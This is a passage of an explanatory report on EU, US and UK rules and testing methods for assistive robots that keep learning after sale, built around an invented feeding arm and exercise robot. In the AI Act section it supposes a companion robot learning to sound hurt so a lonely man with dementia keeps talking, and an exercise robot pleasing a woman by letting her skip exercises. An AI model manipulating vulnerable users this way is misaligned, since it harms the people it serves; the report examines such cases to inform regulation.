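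Under this rule, how a designer divides up the software affects whether outside assessment is compulsory. The invented exercise robot learns when to prompt the woman and which words to use, while a fixed safety layer keeps it at least 1 metre from her. Because the learning does not ensure a safety function, it should not trigger compulsory assessment. The learning would trigger it if the designer let the robot learn what distance was safe for her.

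Other duties in Annex III, the list of health and safety requirements, apply to evolving behaviour whether or not a notified body is involved.

| Duty in Annex III | What it could mean for the invented exercise robot |
|---|---|
| Assess hazards from changes in behaviour that the maker intends and can foresee | The maker considers what happens if prompts move to hours when she is alone |
| Prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during learning, where this could create a hazard | Nothing she or her husband does can teach it to come closer than 1 metre |
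| Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | It cannot learn to follow her into the bathroom |
| Make it possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Someone can pause learning or restore an earlier version |
| Record the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year | The maker can reconstruct why it stopped, or failed to stop |
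| Log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years | An inspector can see which version was running |
| Respond to people appropriately and explain planned actions to operators | It announces that it is about to move, in words she can follow |

The last duty may protect the woman less than it appears to, because the Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Her husband fits that definition, but a person who only receives help from the robot may not. The two record-keeping duties also serve only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, and they give a family no right to see why their robot changed.

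Harm that develops slowly is another weak point. The Regulation's definition of a hazard includes damage to health, which could cover a woman losing strength because her robot has stopped prompting her, but authorities mostly have evidence about sudden injuries at work. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that a study of accidents involving high-risk machinery relies mainly on workplace data, because the figures in the EU's wider injury database were incompatible. That study could inform later changes to the list of machinery needing stricter assessment, but it may include very few injuries from home robots.

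A robot becomes a new product that needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Learning does not automatically meet these conditions, and moving a prompt from 10:00 to 11:00 meets none of them. But if a technician installs software that lets the robot learn its own safe distance, the technician's company may take on the maker's legal duties, including a new assessment.

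### Does "self-evolving" include models frozen before sale?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers any machine-learning model that adapted during training, even if its parameters never change after sale. It reasons that the unpredictability comes from how the model was made. On this reading, a frozen neural network that detects people and stops a machine would need assessment by a notified body.

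The recitals give some support to a narrower reading. In them, the European Union exempts software from compulsory outside assessment if it cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, which suggests that it is exempt. But nobody programmed its responses one by one, so it may not meet the second condition.

The narrower reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and Intertek sells assessments that its broader reading would make more common. Intertek's technical argument still has merit, because a frozen network can fail unpredictably in a home unlike those in its training data.

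The dispute over robots that keep learning is mostly about their fixed parts. Suppose the invented exercise robot uses a frozen network to judge its distance from the woman. Its safety layer would then depend on that network, so the wider reading would require outside assessment, even though the robot learns only about timing and wording at home.

An official answer may not arrive before the law applies. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of official guidance on 5 November 2026, but none covers AI safety functions. The editors had not yet agreed on a draft of the chapter on those functions. The Commission's finished guidance will not be binding, so a maker that relies on the narrower reading should record its reasons and ask a notified body for its view.

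### When a medical device is also a machine

The hypothetical feeding arm has powered moving parts, so it fits the definition of machinery as well as medical device. Under the MDR, it must also meet the health and safety requirements of machinery law where these are more specific than the MDR's own. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that more specific EU law already covers.

The MDR requires makers to manage risks throughout a device's life and to monitor it after sale, but it has no rule specific to software that keeps learning. Machinery law's duties on evolving behaviour are therefore arguably more specific, and the maker of the feeding arm should plan to meet them.

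It is less clear who would check compliance. The MDR applies machinery law's safety requirements but not its assessment procedures. A Class I feeding arm with a learned safety function might therefore go on sale with only its maker's declaration that it complies, while a non-medical robot with the same function would need assessment by a notified body. A regulator might well resist that result for a machine that puts a spoon in someone's mouth. A buyer can avoid the uncertainty by asking for an independent assessment in the contract.

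### The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Machinery and device law deal mainly with physical safety, but the AI Act also covers manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

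Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, it can apply to behaviour that a robot learned without anyone intending it. Suppose a companion robot learns that a lonely man with dementia keeps talking if it sounds hurt when he says goodbye, and he begins to miss meals and sleep. The robot's maker could not defend itself just by saying that no engineer wrote that behaviour. The Act's recitals say that harm may build up over time, but they also allow for causes that the maker could not reasonably foresee or control. Published experiments on chatbots trained on users' ratings would make it hard to call this kind of learning unforeseeable.

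The ban is harder to apply if the hypothetical exercise robot learns to please the woman by letting her skip her exercises. An authority would have to show that the robot exploited her dementia and materially changed her behaviour, even though she might have refused to exercise anyway. Robots that only annoy or mildly mislead people would fall below the ban's threshold of significant harm.

### Feedback loops and planned changes

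The Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and two of them directly concern continual learning.

Under Article 15, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops. The first version of the exercise robot had this kind of loop, since one missed question ended its morning prompts.

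Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. For example, a maker could document that a robot may adjust the pace of an exercise between two tested limits. A general statement that the robot "improves with use" would be a poor basis for the exemption because it does not specify what will change.

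### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed how they apply to machines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the changes marked.

The Act lists some uses of AI as high-risk, and the duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027. The list includes emotion recognition, so a robot that infers from the woman's face or voice whether she is unhappy could be high-risk even if it never touches her. AI in products already covered by EU safety law is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028.

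Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. A Class IIa exercise robot with a learned safety component would have to meet Articles 15 and 43 from August 2028. The hypothetical feeding arm would probably not have to meet either, because a Class I device does not normally need third-party assessment. If a regulator moved the arm to Class IIa, the outcome could depend on whether its learned pause met the new definition of a safety component. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience does not fulfil a safety function, but the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers someone. The pause is meant for comfort, but if it failed, the arm could bring food while the man was still swallowing.

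DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) objects that medical device makers still face overlapping duties. The trade association estimates that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year if freed from double assessment. Some relief may follow, since the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it can limit because device law or another product law already gives equal protection.

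Most of the Act's provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, which has moved to a different part of the Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements equivalent to the Act's to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15 of the Act, so its duty on feedback loops should carry over. Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to copy, so machinery makers are left with the Machinery Regulation's own test of whether they foresaw or planned a change.

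The move may have opened a gap in the ban on exploiting vulnerability. Only a few named articles of the Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 5, which contains the ban, is not among them. On a literal reading, the ban no longer covers learned software that performs a safety function in a machine. It should still cover the software that chooses what the exercise robot says, where manipulation is more likely.

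A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A buyer in 2029 should therefore ask when the model first went on sale as well as when the maker built the robot.

### Liability for what a robot learns

Safety law mostly applies before anyone is hurt, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive determines when a maker has to pay compensation afterwards. The directive treats software as a product. It applies through each member state's national law to products that makers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

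Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the specific needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Under the 1985 directive, a maker could argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within the maker's control.

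Suppose a carer repeatedly taught the hypothetical feeding arm badly, and it learned to stop too close and injured the man's mouth. The carer's role would not reduce what the maker owed the man, although the maker might try to recover some of the money from the carer. The man would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logs.

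Gradual harm is harder to prove. If the woman with the exercise robot grew weaker over a year, her lawyers would have to separate the effects of missed prompts from those of ageing and dementia. The directive eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases, but she would still need to show that the robot probably contributed to her decline. Her best evidence would include records of her strength when the robot was delivered and of its settings over time.

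### ISO 13482 and its revision

Laws set general duties, and makers often use technical standards to meet them. The main standard for non-medical assistive robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It would apply to the invented exercise robot but not the feeding arm, because it excludes medical devices. It also states that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from collisions existed when ISO published it.

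By mid-2026, a final draft of the revision was awaiting formal approval. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* widens the scope to personal and commercial service robots and adds material on functional safety (whether protective systems work when needed), but still excludes medical uses. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists wearable robots and aids for older and disabled people as covered products, but many of these count as medical devices in the EU because they compensate for a disability. A 2024 draft, described in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024), had no requirements for transporting people, although the current edition covers robots that do so. Neither of ISO's summaries mentions learning during use.

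IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents a critique by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use, but Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together.

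The point about enforcement is the weakest, since ISO standards are voluntary and governments handle enforcement. The lack of test methods is more serious for a robot that learns. Two makers could use different tests to assess the risk of the same robot changing its behaviour, and reach opposite conclusions.

Following a standard can help prove compliance with EU law, but only for the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission plans to carry existing machinery standards over to the new Regulation, but to restrict those that do not meet its new requirements, including those on AI. A maker that cites ISO 13482 should therefore show separately how it meets the requirements on evolving behaviour.

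### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain's machinery rules derive from the 2006 EU directive, which has no provisions on self-evolving behaviour. Northern Ireland follows EU law on machinery and medical devices. The hypothetical feeding arm would be a medical device throughout the UK. The exercise robot would mainly fall under general product and machinery rules, and its maker could follow the British version of ISO 13482, which BSI's *Robots at your service* explains to consumers.

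UK product liability law dates from 1987 and still lets a maker argue that a defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That defence could be a serious obstacle for someone injured by behaviour a robot learned later. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* reports a call for government rules specifically for robots that help care for people at home, including companions such as ElliQ.

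### What each regime requires of learning in use

| Regime | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Review of significant changes to cleared devices, unless an authorised plan covers them | Exempt devices and low-risk wellness products may learn without review |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Assessment of foreseeable changes, limits on learned settings, records, and a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | "Self-evolving" has no definition, and the person receiving help may not count as an operator |
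| EU Medical Device Regulation | Risk management and monitoring throughout the device's life | No specific rule on continual learning, and usually no outside assessment for Class I |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Consideration of learning functions and of older and disabled consumers | No specific test or limit |
| AI Act, Article 5, since February 2025 | No exploitation of age or disability that causes significant harm | Slow or minor harm is hard to bring within the ban |
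| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Control of feedback loops, and reassessment of substantial changes not planned in advance | Many Class I devices fall outside, and machinery has to wait for equivalent rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defects, including learned behaviour | Gradual decline is hard to trace to a robot |
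| ISO 13482 | Hazard identification and risk assessment for non-medical robots | Voluntary, with no agreed test for learning in use |
| UK law | General device, machinery and product safety duties | No specific rule on learning, and a defence for defects that arise after supply |

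## Planning and validating changes made in use

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker of a medical device make later changes without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the plan exactly. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain.

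The FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025 under the same title, and the new version describes the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) places the flowchart and six worked examples on the same pages as in the 2024 text, so the FDA probably changed little. A maker should still write its plan from the 2025 wording.

### Which robots can have a plan

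A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and the FDA can authorise it only as part of its review of a device. FDA officials also stressed in a 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that plans are optional. If the invented feeding arm keeps its exemption as a Class I device, there is no submission that could include a plan. The same is true of the invented exercise robot if its maker sells it as a consumer product. A care provider that wants a plan for either robot then has to ask for one in the purchase contract.

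Even when the FDA reviews a device, it can be unclear whether a learned change needs a plan. Makers don't need a new submission each time a user adjusts a dial. If the FDA had authorised the feeding arm with any pause from 8 to 25 seconds, a learned change from 12 to 13 seconds might count as normal operation. But the guidance expressly covers automatic changes to AI models, so the answer may depend on whether learning alters a stored setting or the model itself. Makers can raise such questions before submission through an FDA programme, which the agency recommends to those considering automatic updates.

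### How many devices have one

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The search found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to Eglovitch. The FDA authorised the first of these 43 in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers checked each plan for a list of changes, a protocol for making them, a way of notifying users and an assessment of their impact, and 72% of the plans reported all four.

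Eglovitch does not report whether any of the 43 plans let a device update itself. An authorised plan therefore doesn't show that a device learns in use, so a buyer has to ask whether it does. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argues that rules written for slowly updated devices cause minor problems for models that makers retrain occasionally, but major ones for models that learn in real time. A PCCP clearly helps with occasional retraining. How much it helps with continual learning depends on what the FDA will accept in each of the plan's three parts.

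### Describing the changes

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and must keep it within its intended use. The maker could test a change described as "the pause may vary from 8 to 25 seconds," but "the arm will learn what the user likes" is too vague to test.

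The maker also has to state how, where and how often each change will happen.

| What the maker states | Options in the guidance | Invented feeding arm |
|---|---|---|
| How the change happens | Automatically, or with some human action or decision | The pause can lengthen automatically; the stopping point moves only when the man asks |
| Where it happens | On every device, or as a local adaptation for one site or patient | On one man's arm |
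| How often it happens | Anything from once a year or less to continuously | Between meals, never during one |

The description of a local adaptation should include the local conditions that justify it. For the arm, these would be the man's own requests and answers.

The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes, which it regards as more complex. It will weigh the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes, and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" around automatic updates but gives no method for choosing them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

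None of the FDA's six worked examples involves a device that learns from its user. In each, the maker changes the software and tests it before release. The closest example is software that recommends ventilator settings in hospitals or homes. Its maker retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites concerned.

### Setting out how to test and release them

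The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, performance tests and updates. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data, say which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, and set the pass criteria in advance. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version could miss slow drift. If a new version fails and the fault lies in the planned change, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

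An update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, followed this sequence. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

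If 500 robotic feeding arms each changed a setting once a week, they would produce 500 new versions a week, and nobody could run a clinical test on each. The maker therefore has to test the learning rule that produces the versions, and build into the arm a short automatic check that runs after every change.

The protocol also fixes the reference standard, the FDA's term for what counts as the right answer in a test. In the ventilator example, the maker carries out a planned change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. For the feeding arm, the reference standard for the pause could be the man's answer when asked about it. If the maker later replaced his answer with a camera's estimate of when he had swallowed, the change would no longer follow the plan.

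Users also need to be told about changes. The FDA recommends that labelling state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that it describe changes as they take effect, including site-specific ones. But printed instructions will be out of date if an arm's pause changed yesterday. Eglovitch reports that 70% of the plans that said how they would notify users relied on labels or instructions, while 33% used notices on the device's own interface. For a user who can't pick up a leaflet, it would be better if the arm announced its new pause before the meal.

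The FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for rolling devices back to an earlier version, "if applicable". It doesn't discuss how a rollback can harm someone whose condition has changed since that version was in use, so the maker has to address that risk itself.

### Assessing the changes together

The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the changed device with the unchanged one and sets out the benefits and risks, including bias. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the device makes them all.

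The feeding arm shows why combinations matter. Suppose the spoon travels 40 cm to the man's mouth (ignoring the slower final approach), and a therapist finds he needs at least 13 seconds between bites to swallow safely.

| Settings | Pause | Travel time | Time between bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | 12 seconds | 40 / 8 = 5 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Shortest pause only | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
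| Fastest approach only | 12 seconds | 40 / 10 = 4 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Both | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 12 seconds: too short |

Each change is acceptable alone, but together they bring the food a second too soon. The plan therefore needs a limit on the total time as well as on each setting.

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission. The arm's software should therefore enforce the plan's limits, because the learning rule could otherwise cross them.

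The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

### Developments in 2026

Makers have to carry out planned changes under new FDA quality rules, which are based on the international standard ISO 13485 and took effect on 2 February 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after sale. This could eventually affect robots that use a language model to talk to patients.

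In January 2025, the FDA issued broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives, but has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists the guidance among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with draft advice on generative AI.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which gives regulators principles for writing their own rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the IMDRF document covers only software. A robot maker that also planned to change a motor or a gripper would need to ask each regulator separately.

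### Why counting safe bites is not enough

The usual way to show that a fault is rare is to run the device many times without seeing it. Suppose the maker of the feeding arm wants to show that the spoon hits the man's teeth in fewer than 1 in 10,000 bites. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n clean bites in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

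0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

To show with 95% confidence that a feeding robot's spoon hits the user's teeth no more than once in 10,000 bites, the maker needs about 30,000 bites without a hit (roughly 3 divided by the target rate). At 90 bites a day, that takes 333 days. If the spoon hits the user's teeth once during the test, the maker needs about 47,400 bites in total, or 527 days.

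Even this target is not strict. At 90 bites a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means the spoon hits his teeth about once every 111 days. For choking, the maker might want a rate below 1 in a million, and demonstrating that with one arm would take 91 years.

Using 30 arms would cut the time needed to reach 30,000 bites to about 11 days, but the result would be an average over 30 people. Suppose the spoon hits only one person's teeth, those of a man with neck spasms, once in every 500 of his bites. The average would be one hit in 15,000 bites, which meets the target, even though he would be hit every five or six days.

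With continual learning, the software also doesn't stay the same for 333 days. If the arm changes a setting every night, each version serves only 90 bites. With no faults in 90 bites, the maker can be 95% confident only that that version's fault rate is below about 1 in 30.

The maker can add up the bites from different versions only if it has reason to think the versions are equally safe. To establish that, it has to test the whole range of settings that learning can reach, and then the rule that chooses among them.

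### Testing the extremes and the range between them

In the first tests, the arm feeds a dummy head instead of a person. The head has a force sensor in its mouth, and a machine moves it to imitate leaning, turning and spasms. Testers start with the eight combinations of extreme values for pause, approach speed and stopping point.

The worst case isn't always at the extremes. For example, an arm might move smoothly at 5 and 10 cm per second but shake at 7 and spill soup, so testers also need to try settings in between. If they vary the pause in steps of 1 second, the speed in steps of 1 cm per second and the stopping point in steps of 0.5 cm, there are 18 × 6 × 5 = 540 combinations. Running each 20 times at about 30 seconds a run would take 90 hours, which is practical for a machine.

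Test runs should include deliberate faults, such as a camera error that places the user's lips 2 cm too far away or a learned command above the speed limit, to check that the fixed safety layer still works. The FDA also wants makers to test how software changes affect hardware. For the arm, that includes testing whether worn joints or a heavier spoon change its stopping distance.

The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. By the same logic, if the arm passes only with pauses of 10 seconds or more, the maker should narrow the range. A control policy that retrains itself can't go through this test.

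### Testing the learning rule with simulated users

A setting can be safe for most people and still be wrong for the person using the robot arm. The maker needs to see how the learning rule changes the settings in response to months of feedback.

Testers can use recorded meals to check whether the camera finds the mouth, but not to check what happens once the arm's actions change the course of the meal. A recording of someone reacting to a 12-second pause doesn't show how they would have reacted to a 9-second one. A simulated user, which is a program that gives feedback on whatever the arm does, can supply the missing reactions.

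Different kinds of bad feedback expose different faults.

| Simulated user | Feedback | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | Hits the wrong switch 35% of the time | The pause jumps about |
| Biased | Hits the wrong switch 60% of the time when he wants a longer pause, and 10% when he wants a shorter one | The pause slides to one end of its range |
| Declining | Makes more mistakes each week, then stops pressing | The rule trusts poor signals or treats silence as approval |
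| Changing | Needs 0.1 seconds more each day to swallow | The arm falls behind, or follows him without alerting anyone |
| Joined by a carer | A worker presses for a shorter pause | The arm records the worker's wish as his |

A simple learning rule might lengthen or shorten the pause by half a second after every press. When the biased user wants a longer pause, he hits the correct switch only 40% of the time, so the pause changes by an average of 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1 seconds per press. Instead of growing, it shrinks from 12 seconds to the 8-second minimum after about 40 presses.

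Under a safer rule, the robot lengthens the pause whenever the user presses for a longer one, but asks aloud before shortening it. If the user's spoken answers are right 95% of the time, the average change per press, in seconds, is as follows.

| Learning rule | User | When he wants a longer pause | When he wants a shorter pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after every press | Often wrong | +0.15 | −0.15 |
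| Changes after every press | Biased | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Asks before shortening | Often wrong | +0.32 | −0.13 |
| Asks before shortening | Biased | +0.19 | −0.38 |

The safer rule moves the pause in the right direction in every case. A maker who tested only random errors would have approved both rules. However, when the biased user wants a longer pause, six out of ten presses under the safer rule lead to a question he didn't want, so the arm might wait until the end of the meal to ask its questions.

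Neither rule helps someone who needs more and more time but has stopped pressing, because the pause then stays the same length. The maker would learn from the test that the arm must sometimes prompt the user without waiting for a press, or that a carer must check the pause regularly.

The maker can easily simulate 30,000 users. If none ends up with an unsafe setting, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. But this applies only to people who behave like the simulated users.

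### What simulated users miss

A scripted simulated user does only what its programmer thought of, so it leaves out behaviour such as coughing because the soup is too thin, tensing up because the spoon was frightening the day before, or giving up on the switches and waiting for a daughter to visit. Real people also adapt to the robot, often in ways that nobody can predict well enough to program. Simulated users built on a language model behave in more varied ways, but they can still misrepresent what it is like to eat with a weak neck.

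The same team may also write both the learning rule and the simulated users. If its members assume that people press a switch soon after something goes wrong, both programs will contain that assumption and the test will pass even if it is wrong. The FDA advises keeping test data away from developers. Similarly, someone outside the team, preferably working with disabled people, can write some of the simulated users and keep them secret until the final test.

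The maker can also base the simulations on measurements, such as how often people with spasms hit the wrong switch early and late in a meal. During later trials, the maker should check whether real users behave in ways that no simulated user did and, if so, add that behaviour to the simulations and repeat the test.

### Supervised trials with the intended users

The FDA asks makers whether testing a risk requires a user to interact with the device. A feeding arm clearly needs a test with users. The participants should have the same impairments as the people who will buy the arm, because a test on students using a deliberately unreliable joystick would mostly repeat what the simulations have already shown.

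In the trial, each participant can first try the most extreme settings with an empty spoon, then eat with the baseline settings, and only then turn learning on. A carer trained to deal with choking stays within reach. US rules on research with people apply, including those requiring ethics board review and informed consent.

To find out whether learning helps, researchers should have each person use the arm for two weeks with learning on and two weeks with learning off, in random order. Otherwise, practice could explain any improvement. The researchers should record coughs, refused bites, meal length and whether people liked the arm. At the end, they should ask each person which pause they want and compare the answer with the pause the arm learned.

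A trial like this can't show that a serious problem is rare. If 12 people finish without the problem occurring, it could still affect up to 22% of similar users, at 95% confidence. With 30 people, that upper limit is about 10%. The trial is more useful for finding common problems and checking whether the simulated users were realistic.

The study may also be too short for the settings to move far. Some participants could therefore start with settings near the edge of the range, if a therapist agrees that this is safe for them. The researchers could then see whether the arm's settings move back towards what those participants want.

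### Releasing the robot in stages

After the trial, the maker releases the arm to a few homes and adds more only if the arm stays within limits set in advance. Adding homes makes rare faults easier to find, and faults that develop slowly are more likely to appear if each stage is longer.

| Stage | Homes and time | Bites | Rate that a clean result rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 homes for 60 days | 54,000 | About 1 in 18,000 |
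| Second | 100 homes for 90 days | 810,000 | About 1 in 270,000 |

A first stage of 30 days would be too short, no matter how many homes took part. In the earlier example of a man with a weakening neck, the drifting spoon took 50 days to reach its limit. The first stage for the exercise robot would have to be even longer, perhaps six months, because a woman who exercises less may take that long to become noticeably weaker.

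The bite counts also combine people and settings, so they have the same weakness as the 30-arm test. The maker should look at each home separately, starting with the homes of the people least able to complain.

The maker can also limit the risk by releasing the arm with a narrower range of pauses, such as 10 to 18 seconds, and widening it at the second stage. The plan should describe both ranges and the results that justify the change. Homes that already have the arm should go through the same stages when the maker changes the learning rule.

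### Monitoring across devices and reporting incidents

Only the maker can notice that many robots are learning the same bad lesson. Suppose the maker expects, based on the simulations, that 2% of arms will reach the shortest pause within 90 days. That would be about 4 of 200 arms, but 11 reach it. If the 2% estimate were right, 11 or more would do so by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The maker therefore has good reason to suspend learning and investigate, even though no single household has seen anything unusual.

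This kind of monitoring needs settings and simple counts, not video of people eating. Sending this data to the maker still requires the household's permission. If the household refuses, a carer can read the settings from the arm each month and compare them with the limits.

Monitoring should be closest at the start. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. AI devices on the US market were locked at that time, so this pattern has little to do with continual learning. A robot that learns can have the same early faults and then develop new ones, so monitoring has to continue after the first year.

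US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA asks makers to say how they will track such events for different updates. Two robot arms that learn may behave differently even if they have the same model number and software version, so the report should also include the settings at the time, the recent changes to them and the feedback that led to those changes.

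Many useful warnings fall below the legal threshold. If a carer has started holding the man's head steady so he can reach the spoon, nobody has been injured, but the maker needs to know. A phone number on the arm and a monthly call to each home would catch some of these cases.

### A sample plan for the feeding arm

This plan assumes that the invented arm needs FDA authorisation and that the agency treats learned changes as modifications. It is much shorter than a real plan, and its numbers are invented.

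**Planned changes.** All of them are local to one person's arm. The control policy and the fixed safety layer stay the same.

| Setting | How it changes | Range and baseline | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause between bites | Lengthens automatically; shortens only after a spoken yes | 8 to 25 seconds; baseline 12 | 1 second per meal |
| Approach speed | Slows automatically; speeds up only after a spoken yes | 5 to 10 cm per second; baseline 8 | 0.5 cm per second per day |
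| Stopping point | Moves only at the user's request; a carer watches the next meal | 2 to 4 cm from the lips; baseline 3 | 0.5 cm per request |
| All settings together | The software refuses any change that breaks the limit | At least 13 seconds between bites, or longer if a therapist says so | Not applicable |

**Tests and acceptance limits.** The maker moves to the next stage only if the arm meets every limit in the current one.

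| Stage | Test | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 540 combinations, 20 runs each, with a moving dummy head and deliberate faults | The arm stops and backs away whenever force passes 3 newtons, and never delivers bites less than 13 seconds apart |
| Simulated users | 30,000 users for 90 days each, a third of them written by outsiders | No user gets less than 13 seconds between bites; at most 1% end with a pause over 2 seconds shorter than they want; every user who needs 6 seconds more triggers an alert |
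| Supervised trial | 30 intended users, two weeks with learning and two without | No choking or injury; learning adds fewer than 0.5 coughs per 100 bites, at 95% confidence; the learned pause is within 2 seconds of the person's stated wish for at least 27 people |
| Staged release | 10 homes for 60 days, then 100 homes for 90 days | No choking or injury linked to a learned setting; no more arms at the shortest pause than chance would explain |

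The limit on coughing is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening from the original device that the maker will accept. The FDA uses one in its example of a hospital monitor. That monitor's maker may reduce false alarms only if it still detects nearly as many emergencies as before.

**Stop conditions.** Whenever learning pauses, someone has to check that the current settings are still safe.

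| What happens | Response | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|
| The arm presses with more than 3 newtons, or misplaces the dummy head by 5 mm | The arm stops and a carer feeds the user | A technician, after repairing the arm and repeating the weekly test |
| The user coughs on more than 5 in 100 bites during a week, or the settings use up their combined limit on change | Learning pauses on that arm | A therapist, after checking how the user swallows |
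| A learned setting may have contributed to choking or an injury | That arm stops, and learning pauses on every arm within 24 hours | The maker's head of safety, after finding the cause |
| More than 10 of 200 arms reach the shortest pause within 90 days | Learning pauses on every arm with the same rule | The maker's head of safety, after repeating the tests with simulated users |

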